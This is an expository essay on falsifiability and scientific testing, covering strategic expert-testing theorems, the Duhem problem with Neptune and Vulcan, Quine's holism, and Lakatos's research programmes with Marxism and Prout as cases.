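The theorem concerns experts who are willing to cheat. Olszewski and Sandroni accept that falsifiability is a useful criterion when an honest expert wants to find out whether his theory is false. But the strict demand can also lead an informed expert to say something he knows is wrong. In another of their examples, Alice draws one ball from an urn, and Bob must name at least one colour as impossible. Suppose there are five colours. If Bob has looked inside and seen all five, he must misreport what he saw to be paid. He will name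 the rarest colour, which makes up at most a fifth of the balls, so he can safely accept if the pay is at least a fifth of the fine. An ignorant Bob who names a colour at random has a one-in-five chance of being refuted, so he can accept on the same terms.

Making Bob exclude two colours doesn't help Alice. The ignorant expert's risk rises to two fifths, but so does the risk of an expert who knows that the five colours are equally common. Although that expert is fully informed, he can't choose a safer exclusion than someone guessing could. This is a problem because the contract has to be one that *every* informed expert would accept, including him.

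### When an informed expert can learn more

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) reply that falsifiability can identify worthless theories if the informed expert can acquire more information. In their model, he starts with the best current beliefs and can pay to learn more before he commits himself.

Suppose, for example, that there are two colours, Alice pays £45, and the fine is £100. An ignorant expert who excludes a colour at random expects £45 − £50 = −£5, so he declines. An expert who knows that the colours are equally common would also decline if he had to announce a theory straight away. But if he can first spend £5 on a study that predicts the ball's colour correctly nine times in ten, he expects £45 − £5 − £10 = £30, so he accepts.

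In general, let *n* be the number of outcomes, *c* the cost of the study, and *q* the informed expert's chance of being refuted after it. Alice has to find a level of pay *u* such that

*qd* + *c* < *u* < *d*/*n*

The left-hand side is what the contract costs the informed expert, and the right-hand side is what it costs someone who guesses. The left is smaller only if studying reduces the risk well below 1/*n*. Alice can cover an expensive study by raising the pay and the fine together, but she can't do anything if there is nothing more to learn. The ignorant expert must also be unable to use the study. If he could buy the same prediction, he would accept the contract too, but this would hardly be a problem for Alice because he would no longer be ignorant.

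This doesn't fix the long-run contract, in which an ignorant Bob profits whatever the pay and the fine. Alice has to stop him from ruling out an outcome as improbable as he likes, for instance by requiring him to rule out one of two colours.

### Tests that an ignorant expert cannot pass

Alice could instead pay Bob later, if the data support his theory. Olszewski and Sandroni show that, under some technical conditions, an ignorant expert will accept any contract of this kind that informed experts would always accept. They treat the problem as a game between Bob and Nature. Whatever probabilities Nature uses to choose the sequence of data, a theory that states those probabilities correctly would do well. A standard theorem about such games then implies that Bob has a single way of choosing a theory at random that does well against every sequence.

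They did find a contract that works, and it uses Popper's swans. Alice observes one swan per period. Under any theory, the first black swan is unlikely to turn up extremely late, because the probabilities of all its possible dates can't add up to more than one. So for each theory Alice can find a number *m* for which the theory implies at most a 1 per cent chance that the first *m* swans are white and a black one appears afterwards. If each swan has an independent 1 per cent chance of being black under the theory, *m* is 459. Alice pays Bob £2 in advance and fines him £100 if the first black swan appears after period *m*.

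An informed expert accepts because he expects to lose at most £1 in fines. An ignorant one can pick his theory at random, but there is some number that exceeds the value of *m* for nearly every theory he might pick. In the worst case, the first black swan arrives just after that many white ones, and he almost certainly pays the fine. Olszewski and Sandroni conclude that refutation is a better guide for research than verification, as Popper thought, although Popper's falsifiability criterion doesn't show this.

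The swan contract depends heavily on Bob's pessimism. In the earlier theorem, pessimism made the result stronger, because even the most cautious expert accepted. With the swan contract, a slightly less pessimistic Bob might think that a first black swan after a million white ones is too unlikely to worry about, take the £2, and very likely keep it.

An ignorant expert can also use random exclusion to pass tests that grade probabilities. Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, considers a test that passes a forecaster if the forecast gave what happened a higher probability than a fixed benchmark did. If the benchmark is a fair coin, Bob's theory about ten observations passes 1,023 times in 1,024, because it gives each permitted sequence a probability of 1/1,023, while the benchmark gives it 1/1,024. Earlier work that Pomatto reviews established that if a test finishes in finite time and rarely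 fails a true expert, *whatever the truth may be*, then an ignorant expert can pass it.

Pomatto therefore assumes that the truth lies within a set of theories agreed on beforehand, which he calls a paradigm. He proves that a test that cannot be gamed exists exactly when some average of the theories in the set gives forecasts far from those of every theory in it. For example, suppose everyone accepts that Alice is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. An average over the possible biases raises its forecast for heads after a long run of heads, which no fixed-bias theory does, so this average can serve as the benchmark. If the benchmark starts by treating every bias as equally likely, and 70 of 100 tosses land heads, a forecaster passes only by having named a chance of heads between about 0.60 and 0.79. Someone who picked a number between 0 and 1 at random would pass about 20 per cent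 of the time, or about 3 per cent with 10,000 tosses.

Other restrictions work too. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, require the expert to name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about later frequencies. An ignorant expert can't game this test if the theories can be learned from data. *Claim Validation* (2014) connects the problem with Hume. Ignorant experts can evade rejection if they may go on doubting that all swans are white, however many white ones they have seen, but a tester can expose them if they must accept general claims with enough evidence.

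All of these solutions require Alice to know something about the subject before she starts, at least which theories to allow. When she knows too little for that, she can hire a second expert.

### Comparing experts with each other

*Comparative testing of experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein 2008) shows that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify that expert to any desired accuracy within a fixed time. The test multiplies together the probabilities each expert gave to what actually happened, and picks the expert with the larger product. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time and Bob's rival knows this. Bob predicts a fair coin, except that he rules out one randomly chosen sequence. If 70 of 100 tosses land heads, the rival's forecasts gave the observed sequence about 3,700 times the probability that Bob's did. Bob could narrowly beat a fixed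 benchmark, but he can't reliably beat someone who knows the true probabilities. Whatever he predicts, the chance that his product is at least 20 times his rival's is at most 1 in 20. If the coin is fair, the test can't separate the two experts, but Bob's forecasts are then nearly perfect, so anyone who uses them loses little.

Feinberg and Stewart (2008) point out in *Testing Multiple Forecasters* that this test gives no protection if both experts are guessing. Their own test builds on calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, unemployment rises in about 40 per cent of the months for which they gave a 40 per cent chance of a rise. An ignorant forecaster can achieve this by randomizing. Feinberg and Stewart look separately at the months in which one expert said 40 per cent and another said 30. Unemployment can't have risen in both 40 and 30 per cent of those months, so if the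 experts keep disagreeing in this way, at least one of them fails.

A true expert always passes this test in the long run, and an ignorant one fails unless the true process belongs to a "small" set. A stricter version has some power even when nobody is informed, but it fails some true experts, and ignorant experts can defeat it if they coordinate their random choices. "Small" is also meant in a topological sense, and a set that is small in this sense can still be very likely. For example, the sequences of coin tosses in which the share of heads settles at about half form a small set, but a fair coin is practically certain to produce one of them.

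To avoid ever preferring the wrong expert, a tester must sometimes give no verdict. In *On Comparison Of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017) prove this for tests that can run forever, and find that there is essentially only one reasonable test of this kind.

Comparing experts is harder when they recommend decisions and Alice sees only what follows from the decision taken. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) gives the example of a government and an opposition whose proposals nobody tries out. If the two sides choose at the same time, the public can find out which is better informed by scoring each observation and averaging the scores, but no scoring rule works in general if one side responds to the other. Even a rule that works can encourage bad government, because politicians who want to win the comparison don't necessarily choose what is best for the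 public. With two options, no scoring rule that identifies the better-informed side can guarantee the public more than half of the achievable benefit, which it could also get by tossing a coin.

### How much a theory rules out

Bob's theory about ten observations is refutable, but Alice learns almost nothing from its survival. The likelihood ratio in its favour, compared with a fair coin, is 1,024/1,023, or about 1.001. If another expert rules out every sequence except one, and that one occurs, the likelihood ratio is 1,024, because a random guess would be right only once in 1,024 attempts. Both theories were falsifiable, and anyone could have produced either in a minute, but only the second ran a serious risk of being refuted. People ignore this difference when they ask only whether anything could prove a theory wrong, but Popper's idea that falsifiability comes in degrees allows for it.

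Alice still shouldn't insist that every theory rule out a great deal. An expert who knows that a coin is fair can't make a bold prediction about the next ten tosses, and such a rule would drive that expert away or encourage a false claim. She could let experts decide how much their theories rule out, and give them more credit when a riskier prediction succeeds. She would also need to know how many people had tried, because if a thousand people each announce a different sequence of ten tosses, one of them will almost certainly be right.

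## Why a failed prediction counts against a group of assumptions

In Olszewski and Sandroni's contracts, Alice knows that a theory was wrong as soon as she observes something it ruled out. Most scientific theories don't work like that. We can use Newton's law of gravitation to calculate how strongly any two bodies attract each other, but to predict where a planet will be tonight, we also need assumptions about what other bodies are nearby, how heavy they are and how they were moving last week. If the planet turns up somewhere else, the mistake may be in the law or in one of these assumptions.

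A theory's auxiliary assumptions are the further claims about instruments, conditions or background facts that people need to derive a prediction from it. The trouble these assumptions cause is now called the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem (1861–1916). The historian of philosophy Roger Ariew dates the core of Duhem's argument to 1894.

### Duhem's argument

We can write H for the hypothesis under test, A<sub>1</sub> to A<sub>n</sub> for the auxiliary assumptions, and O for the prediction. The argument in Duhem's *Physical Theory and Experiment* then goes like this:

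- If H and A<sub>1</sub> to A<sub>n</sub> are all true, then O is true.
- O is false.
- So at least one of H and A<sub>1</sub> to A<sub>n</sub> is false.

To conclude that H is false, a physicist has to add that A<sub>1</sub> to A<sub>n</sub> are true, and the experiment doesn't show that. In the 1830s, for example, Uranus was not where astronomers had predicted. Their prediction relied on at least these claims:

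- H: Newton's laws of motion and gravitation are true.
- A<sub>1</sub>: Nothing except the Sun and the known planets pulls noticeably on Uranus.
- A<sub>2</sub>: Astronomers have the right masses and orbits for those bodies.
- A<sub>3</sub>: The earlier observations of Uranus, from which they worked out its orbit, are accurate.
- A<sub>4</sub>: Their telescopes and clocks work as they think.
- A<sub>5</sub>: Nobody has made a mistake in the arithmetic.

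Six statements can be true or false in 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 combinations. The failed prediction rules out the one in which all six are true and leaves the other 63. An astronomer who is certain of A<sub>1</sub> to A<sub>5</sub> can still conclude that Newton's theory is false, but Duhem points out that this conclusion is only as justified as the astronomer's confidence in the assumptions.

Duhem also gave a case in which physicists knew how to keep a hypothesis after its prediction failed. F. E. Neumann had proposed that polarised light vibrates parallel to its plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener deduced that two beams meeting at a certain angle should then produce light and dark bands, but he found none. Wiener had also assumed, however, that brightness depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's proposal fits the result if brightness depends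 on the average potential energy instead.

Newton's particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the opposite. Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water. François Arago, who had suggested the experiment, had thought that such a result would refute the particle theory and establish the wave theory, and many physicists thought it had done so. Duhem objected that Newton's prediction depended on further assumptions about how water acts on the particles, so a different particle theory might have survived. He added that even if the experiment had refuted every particle theory, light might have been something that nobody had thought of yet. By the time Duhem wrote, Maxwell had described light as an electrical disturbance. Physicists later went back to particles of light, the photons of quantum theory, though these are very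 different from Newton's.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Alexis Bouvard published tables of Uranus's future positions in 1821, but the planet strayed from them. Astronomers drew up new tables, and it strayed from those too. *Karl Popper, meet the Hydra*, a LessWrong post about the episode, says that a naive reader of Popper would have thrown out Newton's theory at this point. Astronomers doubted A<sub>1</sub> instead. By 1834 some suspected that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, but it took another decade of observations to work out where that planet had to be. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each calculated its position, and observers found the planet, Neptune, in 1846.

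In 1859 Le Verrier found a similar problem with Mercury. The point in Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun moves slowly round the Sun. According to Newton's theory, the pull of the other planets should move it by 532 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but the observed figure was 574. Le Verrier again suspected an unknown planet, Vulcan, this time between Mercury and the Sun.

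The Sun's glare would nearly always hide such a planet, so astronomers hoped to catch it crossing the Sun's face or during an eclipse. Observers reported seeing it in 1859, 1860 and 1878. Each time, astronomers used the report to predict when it would be visible again, but nobody could confirm the sighting. A belt of asteroids might have had the same effect as a planet, so these failures didn't refute Newton's theory, and people were still searching for Vulcan in 1908. In 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity, which he had developed on other grounds, accounted for the missing 42 arcseconds, so this time the fault lay in H, Newton's theory.

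Astronomers in 1859 probably could not have known that the second case would turn out differently. Le Verrier changed the same assumption both times, and both changes satisfied Popper's rule against ad hoc rescues, because each gave astronomers a new planet to look for. The success with Neptune was, if anything, a reason to expect Vulcan. In hindsight, an error in Newton's law was most likely to show up in Mercury's orbit, because Mercury is the planet closest to the Sun, where the Sun's gravity is strongest. But Uranus was the most distant planet known in 1840, and an astronomer could have suspected just as reasonably that the law failed at great distances.

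The cases looked alike until people searched for the planets. An astronomer can choose the mass and orbit of a hypothetical planet to fit the error it was meant to explain, so a good fit is weak evidence that the planet exists. Finding the planet where the calculation puts it is much stronger evidence. In 1859 Le Verrier could have said how bright Vulcan should be, when it should cross the Sun, and how many missed crossings would count against it. Popper wanted scientists to say in advance what would refute a theory, and this may often be easier to do for an assumption proposed to rescue a theory than for the whole theory.

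The discovery of Neptune didn't show that Newton's theory was true, either. Astronomers were right to blame A<sub>1</sub> for the failed prediction, but the theory was still false.

### Testing the assumptions separately

Duhem thought physicists couldn't avoid this problem by checking each assumption separately before using it. He compared the physicist to a doctor rather than a watchmaker. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel, but a doctor can't dissect the patient and has to work out what is wrong from symptoms that affect the whole body.

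Duhem's main example was again Newton, who believed he had drawn his law of gravitation from observation, starting with Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Duhem argued that Newton's theory contradicts Kepler's laws. Under Kepler's laws, planets follow exact ellipses, but if Newton is right, the planets also pull on one another and so depart slightly from those ellipses. Astronomers therefore had to test the theory by calculating these departures and comparing them with what they saw. That comparison relied on the laws of motion and the optics of their telescopes as well as the law of gravitation.

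Duhem's comparison with the doctor makes the situation sound worse than it usually is. Verhaegh's *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism* discusses the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of a woman who takes a pregnancy test. She has to assume that the test is reliable, but its result gives her no reason to revise that assumption. Finding out how reliable the test is requires a different experiment, such as trying it on many women who are already known to be pregnant or not. She may doubt her result, but she can't reasonably blame the test's design just because she dislikes the result.

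Testing the same hypothesis H in different ways also helps. Suppose H yields one prediction with assumptions A and another with assumptions B, and A and B have nothing in common. If both predictions fail, anyone who wants to keep H has to find one mistake in A and another in B. That is possible, but it requires two separate errors, whereas a single error in H would explain both failures.

One summer LIGO, an instrument for detecting gravitational waves, picked up false signals from ravens pecking at frost on its cooling pipes. Physicists had not thought to list the absence of ravens among their assumptions. They could still guard against such local faults because LIGO has two detectors 3,000 kilometres apart, and ravens at one site don't disturb the other. When both detectors recorded the same signal in 2015, with a delay that fitted a wave travelling at the speed of light, local faults became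 a much less plausible explanation.

### Quine's stronger claim

Duhem meant his argument to apply to physics. He contrasted physics with physiology, where someone who believes that certain nerve roots control movement can cut one, watch whether the animal still moves, and describe what happens without relying on that theory. He admitted, though, that a physiologist who uses a thermometer trusts physicists' theories about thermometers. Philosophers have since tended to think that the problem arises in every science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* points out that nobody can test what a gene does without assuming a good deal about how genes work and what the other genes are doing.

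The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine went much further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that all our beliefs, including mathematics and logic, face experience together. "Any statement can be held true come what may", he wrote, if we are willing to change enough of the others. Suppose someone believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street, but walks down it and sees only wooden ones. That person could keep the belief by deciding that this is some other street, that the wooden houses are a hallucination, or, in the last resort, that a law of logic is wrong. Quine also held that no statement is safe from revision, and mentioned a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law of the excluded middle, which says that either a statement or its negation is true.

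Quine thought that people prefer to disturb their beliefs as little as possible and to keep them simple, so nearly everyone would give up their belief in the brick houses before pleading hallucination. In 1991 he called his earlier statement of the view "needlessly strong" and said that a prediction depends on a chunk of science, not all of it. Many philosophers took this as a retreat, but Verhaegh argues that Quine had only changed his emphasis.

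Duhem claims that a failed experiment shows that a group of assumptions contains an error, but not where the error is. Quine adds that we could keep any assumption in the group. Only Quine's addition would make every theory unfalsifiable in the everyday sense, and it doesn't follow from Duhem's argument.

### Whether a rescue exists, and whether it is reasonable

Adolf Grünbaum, who also argued that Freud's theories are testable, objected that somebody has to find the rescue. To keep H as an explanation of what happened, its supporters need a new set of assumptions, A′, such that

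(H and A′) implies what people actually observed.

Duhem's argument shows only that the hypothesis H and the old assumptions can't all be true. It doesn't guarantee that there is a suitable set of new assumptions, A′, that would save H. Grünbaum (1959), in *The Duhemian Argument*, insisted that the existence of such a set has to be shown case by case.

If anything may count as A′, there is always a suitable A′, but the claim that one exists is then trivial. Laudan (1965), in *Grünbaum on "The Duhemian Argument"*, notes that the simplest choice is the observation itself. For example, Newton's laws and "Uranus is where we saw it" together imply that Uranus is where we saw it. One can also change what words mean. In an example of Grünbaum's that Verhaegh recounts, someone claims that ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic, sees people drink it without harm, and saves the claim by using "ordinary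 buttermilk" to mean arsenic. Quine found Grünbaum's criticism persuasive and told him in a 1962 letter that his own thesis, as he had used it, was "probably trivial".

Grünbaum also claimed to have a counterexample from the geometry of physical space, in which an experiment could conclusively refute a single hypothesis. Millman (1990), in *Falsification and Grünbaum's Duhemian theses*, concludes that the counterexample fails, but Grünbaum's main objection doesn't depend on it.

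Laudan thought Grünbaum's objection didn't apply to Duhem, because Duhem never said that a hypothesis can always be rescued. Duhem's text mostly supports this reading, but he did write that physicists would "undoubtedly" have built a particle theory to fit Foucault's experiment if they had thought the task worthwhile. He didn't describe such a theory, so Grünbaum's objection does apply to that claim.

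In a later paper, *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Laudan distinguishes making a theory compatible with an observation from making it imply the observation. In the 1830s, astronomers could have saved Newton's theory by giving up A<sub>1</sub> without replacing it. Newton's laws would then have been compatible with any path Uranus took, but nobody could have used them to predict its path or to explain the many earlier observations that did fit. By adding Neptune, with a definite mass and orbit, astronomers could derive the path that Uranus actually followed. Scientists can always make a theory compatible with an observation by giving up other assumptions, but they usually lose much of their ability to predict and explain. Nobody has proved that they can always find assumptions that make the theory imply the observation.

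Even the second kind may not be reasonable. Laudan accuses Quine of treating whatever is logically possible as rational. He says that if keeping a theory were always as reasonable as dropping it, the flat Earth theory would be as sound as the theory that the Earth is a slightly flattened sphere. He adds that no serious account of evidence treats two theories as equally good just because they imply the same observations. Popper, for example, gave more credit to a theory that predicted a result than to one devised afterwards to fit it.

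The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a reply on Quine's behalf. Our standards for good reasoning are also beliefs, so in Quine's view we could revise them too, and Laudan can't take them for granted. This is a problem for anyone who wants to justify those standards from scratch. It matters much less in a dispute like the one over Vulcan, where the planet's supporters and critics agreed on what counted as a sighting and why it needed confirming.

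### Good sense

Duhem thought that physicists should use "good sense" to choose among the remaining possibilities. He imagined two physicists facing the same failed prediction. One keeps the basic assumptions and adds corrections, and the other replaces a basic assumption. Both are being logical, but good sense may show that one of them is unreasonable. It may be rash to abandon a successful theory that needs only a small correction, or childish to keep correcting a theory that is failing everywhere. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the particle theory of light for years with one correction after another, and gave it up after Foucault's experiment. In Duhem's view, logic didn't force Biot to give it up, but he would have lacked good sense if he had held out much longer.

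Duhem admitted that good sense is vague and that both sides in a long quarrel usually claim to have it. He also thought that vanity clouds it by making physicists too lenient towards their own theories and too harsh towards other people's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the story of Neptune and Vulcan shows how little good sense helps. Le Verrier seems to have had no less of it in 1859, when he wrongly proposed Vulcan, than in 1846, when he correctly predicted Neptune.

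In most cases the choice is easier than that. Norton (1994), in *Science and Certainty*, observes that scientists are usually glad to find even one theory that fits the evidence. He describes how Jacques Benveniste's group in Paris reported in 1988 that an antibody still had biological effects after they had diluted it to one part in 10<sup>120</sup>. At that dilution, the sample almost certainly contained no molecules of the antibody. The result implied that much of biochemistry was wrong. The deputy editor of *Nature*, which published the paper, said the results had to be wrong even though nobody had disproved them. The journal sent investigators, including a professional conjuror, who found serious faults in the experiments.

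When Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced in 1989 that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature, many laboratories tried to repeat the experiment. Norton thinks scientists took the claim more seriously because it didn't obviously conflict with any fundamental law. In both cases, scientists looked for the error where they had the least independent evidence. That policy is sensible and more definite than "good sense".

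That policy can also protect a mistake for a long time. For thousands of years people were certain that light travels in straight lines, and carpenters and surveyors used light to check whether things were straight. When Francesco Grimaldi observed light spreading at the edges of objects, physicists at first attributed it to some source of error. Duhem says that optics made remarkable progress once they stopped explaining the observation away.

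### Popper's reply

In a note to *Falsifiability*, Popper says that Duhem rejected crucial experiments because he thought of them as ways to verify a theory, whereas Popper believed they could falsify one. This deals with only one of Duhem's two objections to Foucault's experiment, that there might be a third theory. The other was that the experiment didn't refute the particle hypothesis.

A better reply is Popper's 1982 point that falsifiability is purely a matter of logic. On this view, Duhem's problem arises only when scientists must decide what a failed prediction refutes, and "All swans are white" remains falsifiable whatever they decide.

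A report of a black swan contradicts the claim that all swans are white without any further assumptions. But no report of Uranus's positions contradicts Newton's laws by itself, since some unseen body could have pulled the planet there. To get a contradiction, we have to add that there was no such body. Popper's definition requires a potential falsifier to describe something observable at a particular place and time, and nobody can observe the absence of such a body in that way. Newton's laws are therefore falsifiable together with a list of the bodies involved. Popper could accept this, because he often applied his criterion to whole systems of statements, but it means that Duhem's problem affects the logic of falsifiability as well as decisions in the laboratory.

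For the same reason, some claims that rule out nothing by themselves can still be tested as part of a group. Duhem gave the example of a chemical law, roughly that when the same elements form different compounds, the proportions differ by whole-number factors. A given amount of carbon, for instance, combines with twice as much oxygen in carbon dioxide as in carbon monoxide. If a chemist measured 2.0137 times as much, the whole numbers 20,137 and 10,000 would fit. Whole numbers can be found to fit any measurement, so no measurement could refute the law. (Chemists usually say *small* whole numbers, which does rule something out.) Duhem thought that such a law could still be rejected along with the rest of a chemical theory whose predictions kept failing. Someone who shows that a claim is unfalsifiable on its own therefore still has to ask what it predicts in combination with other claims.

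The observation itself can also be wrong. Popper held that scientists decide which observation reports to accept, and Thornton (2007), in *Popper, Basic Statements and the Quine-Duhem Thesis*, argues that this should have pushed Popper towards Quine's position. Popper himself, in a passage that Verhaegh quotes, thought scientists had been "reasonably successful" in tracing refutations to particular parts of their theories. They eventually traced the errors in the predictions for Uranus, 25 years after Bouvard's tables, and for Mercury, 56 years after Le Verrier's work. In the meantime they kept Newton's laws and looked for something else to change, a policy Lakatos later described as protecting a theory's core.

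## Central and outlying claims in a research programme

Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's laws when Uranus and Mercury strayed from their predicted paths. But people can use the same policy to keep a worthless theory forever. To tell good uses of the policy from bad ones, he asked whether the changes people make to save a theory lead to discoveries.

### The core and the protective belt

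Lakatos divided a research programme into a core of central claims and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions and particular hypotheses. When a prediction fails, the programme's supporters keep the core and change the belt. In a lecture quoted on the blog Oddly Influenced (2026), Lakatos said that a core has at most five postulates. The core of Newton's programme was his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. Its belt held whatever else astronomers needed for a prediction, such as the number of planets, their masses and the way the atmosphere bends light.

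Because of the Duhem problem, scientists can logically blame a failed prediction on any of the assumptions behind it. Supporters of a programme limit this choice with a rule, which Lakatos called the negative heuristic, against directing a refutation at the core. They therefore have to look for the error in the belt, and the core is irrefutable only because they have decided to treat it that way.

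Supporters also have a rough plan for developing the belt, which Lakatos called the positive heuristic. In his account, Newton first worked out the orbit of a single point-like planet around a fixed, point-like Sun. This model contradicted Newton's third law, which implies that the planet also pulls on the Sun, so he had both circle their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, replaced the points with solid balls, and later included the balls' spin and the planets' pull on one another. No failed prediction prompted these changes. Newton knew that the early models were false, so he could have learned little about gravitation from a mismatch between them and observations.

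Lecture slides by the philosopher of science Peter Godfrey-Smith (2020) distinguish changes within a research programme from changes in the collection of programmes that make up a field. Within a programme, researchers change only the belt of outlying claims. Researchers who give up the core of central claims move to another programme, and a programme ends when too few researchers remain in it.

Lakatos sometimes played down observation too much. In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer found a formula for the lines in hydrogen's spectrum, and Niels Bohr's model of the atom later explained it. Lakatos claimed that physicists would have derived the formula from their theories anyway, and that science would hardly have slowed down without Balmer. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn replied, in a passage Oddly Influenced quotes, that Lakatos "could not, for example, be more mistaken" about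 the formula's part in Bohr's work.

### When a law is a definition

A claim can also look irrefutable because people are using it as a definition. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson argued that physicists use a law such as F = ma (force equals mass times acceleration) in several ways, including as a definition of force and as an empirical claim.

Suppose a physicist attaches a stretched spring to a 2-kilogram trolley, and the trolley accelerates at 3 metres per second squared. If she has no other way to measure the force, she can use the law to calculate it:

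F = 2 × 3 = 6 newtons

No result could have contradicted the law, because a different acceleration would only have led her to calculate a different force. She then stretches the same spring by the same amount and attaches it to a 3-kilogram trolley. If the spring again pulls with a force of 6 newtons, the law predicts an acceleration of 6/3 = 2 metres per second squared. An acceleration of 1.5 would contradict this prediction, although she would probably check the wheels for friction before doubting the law.

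Whether F = ma is falsifiable depends on whether someone is using it as a claim about the world or as a definition of force. Both uses are legitimate, but it is a mistake to switch between them in the middle of an argument. Someone who presents a claim as a discovery about the world can't defend it against a contrary result by saying that it was true by definition.

### Progress and degeneration

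Lakatos judged a programme by the results of changes to its protective belt. A change is theoretically progressive if the new version makes predictions that the old one didn't, and empirically progressive if observers then confirm at least some of them. A programme degenerates when its supporters only adjust it to fit facts they already know. Adding Neptune was progressive in both senses, but adding Vulcan was only theoretically progressive because nobody could confirm that the planet existed.

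In *Science and Pseudoscience*, a talk from 1973, Lakatos gave the example of Halley's comet. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet seen in 1682 would come back, and it did, after both men were dead. Halley gave only a rough date, around the end of 1758, though Lakatos said he had calculated the return to the minute. A later calculation that allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn was still wrong by about a month. Even so, few people without Newton's theory would have expected the comet at all.

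It isn't always clear which facts count as new. Einstein accounted for Mercury's odd motion in 1915, but astronomers had known about it for decades. If a new fact has to be one that nobody has observed yet, his theory gets no credit for explaining Mercury's motion. Lakatos later adopted a proposal by his colleague Elie Zahar, who counted a fact as new if the theorist hadn't used it to construct the theory. Mercury's motion can count under that definition, but to decide whether it does, we have to know how Einstein arrived at his theory. He had tried an earlier version on Mercury in 1913 and got the wrong answer, so he had the planet in mind.

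### Marx and the poverty of workers

Lakatos used Marxism as his example of a degenerating programme. In a talk quoted by Oddly Influenced, he said Marxism had predicted "the absolute impoverishment of the working class" and that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society. Workers in the industrial countries became richer, and the revolution came in Russia. Lakatos complained in *Science and Pseudoscience* that Marxists explained each failure, for example by using a theory of imperialism to account for rising living standards. He thought they had made up these explanations after the event, and that Marxism had never successfully predicted a surprising new fact.

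Oddly Influenced replies that one of the explanations was there from early on. In an 1850 address, Marx warned that the workers' opponents would try to bribe them with disguised alms and break their revolutionary strength by "temporarily rendering their situation tolerable". A Marxist could say this happened in the twentieth century, when Franklin Roosevelt set out to save American capitalism and governments in western Europe, worried about communism, expanded their welare states. Marx's prediction about wages is also uncertain, since he wrote in *Capital* that the worker's situation must grow worse "be his payment high or low".

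The blog's more exact version of the prediction is that workers' wealth, excluding any bribes, falls over time, with small ups and downs. Bribes may keep the total steady or raise it for a while, but by the time of the revolution the total will be lower than it was at the start. The prosperity of workers in 1960 does not refute this version, because their wealth may still fall before a revolution. Only a revolution by workers who are better off than their ancestors would refute it. The blog compares this to a prediction about what kind of star explodes, which nobody can check for a given star until that star explodes.

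Restating the prediction answers the charge that rising wages had already refuted Marx, but if the revolution never comes, no observation will ever count against the restated version. Astronomers can also check their claim on other stars that have exploded, whereas a Marxist who says that each prosperous country has yet to reach its revolution has very little to check.

Lakatos's main question was whether the idea of the bribe has led to any new predictions that came true. Oddly Influenced suggests three for the United States. If welfare programmes existed to keep workers away from communism, they should have shrunk once the Soviet Union fell, and so inequality of wealth should have grown, the minimum wage should have lost value, and union membership should have declined. All three happened, but they began before the Soviet Union fell in 1991. The share of American workers in unions peaked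 in the 1950s, the federal minimum wage was worth most in 1968, and inequality of wealth was rising by the 1980s. The blog also made these predictions long after the events, so they are weak evidence of progress.

Its other argument is better. Some Marxists became social democrats, who stopped predicting a revolution and expected reforms to keep improving workers' lives. The welfare states that Popper took as refuting Marx were what social democrats expected, so the same observation counted against the older theory and in favour of its successor. Social democrats also worked to bring about those reforms, so they succeeded partly by carrying out a plan and not just by forecasting correctly. But Lakatos can't reasonably condemn the whole family of theories for what Marx predicted at the beginning without first saying what its core was. If the core includes an inevitable revolution, social democrats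 left the programme. If it only includes the claim that class conflict drives history, many of them stayed in it, and the programme did better than he allowed.

### How long to wait

Lakatos set no deadline for a degenerating programme to recover, because some recover after a very long time. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight turned out to be about 35.5. Prout's supporters suspected that the samples were impure, but the figure stayed the same however carefully chemists purified them. About a century after Prout's proposal, physicists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom that ordinary chemical methods don't separate. About 76 per cent of the atoms have a weight close to 35, and the other 24 per cent have a weight close to 37:

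(0.76 × 35) + (0.24 × 37) ≈ 35.5

The supporters were right to suspect a mixture but wrong about how to separate it. Under a rule that gave every programme fifty years, they would have had to stop in 1865.

Paul Feyerabend, an Austrian philosopher who denied that science has any fixed method, thought that letting scientists wait for a degenerating programme to recover left Lakatos with no rule at all. In "Consolations for the Specialist" (1970) he argued that Lakatos's test has practical force only with a time limit, but that any limit would be arbitrary because scientists who may wait that long may as well wait a little longer.

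Lakatos had urged his friend Feyerabend to write down his "strange ideas" so that they could publish them with a reply, but Lakatos died in February 1974 before writing his reply (Motterlini 2013). He had already dealt with this objection in a 1971 paper, however. He said that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with telling people what to do. In Lakatos's view, a scientist may reasonably stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, but must not deny its poor record or deceive themselves about the risk.

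This is a good answer for a scientist choosing what to work on, but Lakatos also wrote that journals should refuse papers from degenerating programmes and that foundations should refuse to fund the programmes. That is advice, and if everyone followed it, programmes like Prout's would find it much harder to recover. A foundation could avoid the problem by giving most of its money to progressive programmes and a little to the others, adjusting the shares as the programmes' records change. It would then never have to set a date for giving up on a programme. But Lakatos's test doesn't determine how large the shares should be, and Feyerabend was right that two people could agree completely about a programme's record and still make opposite decisions.

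### The four levels of evolutionary psychology

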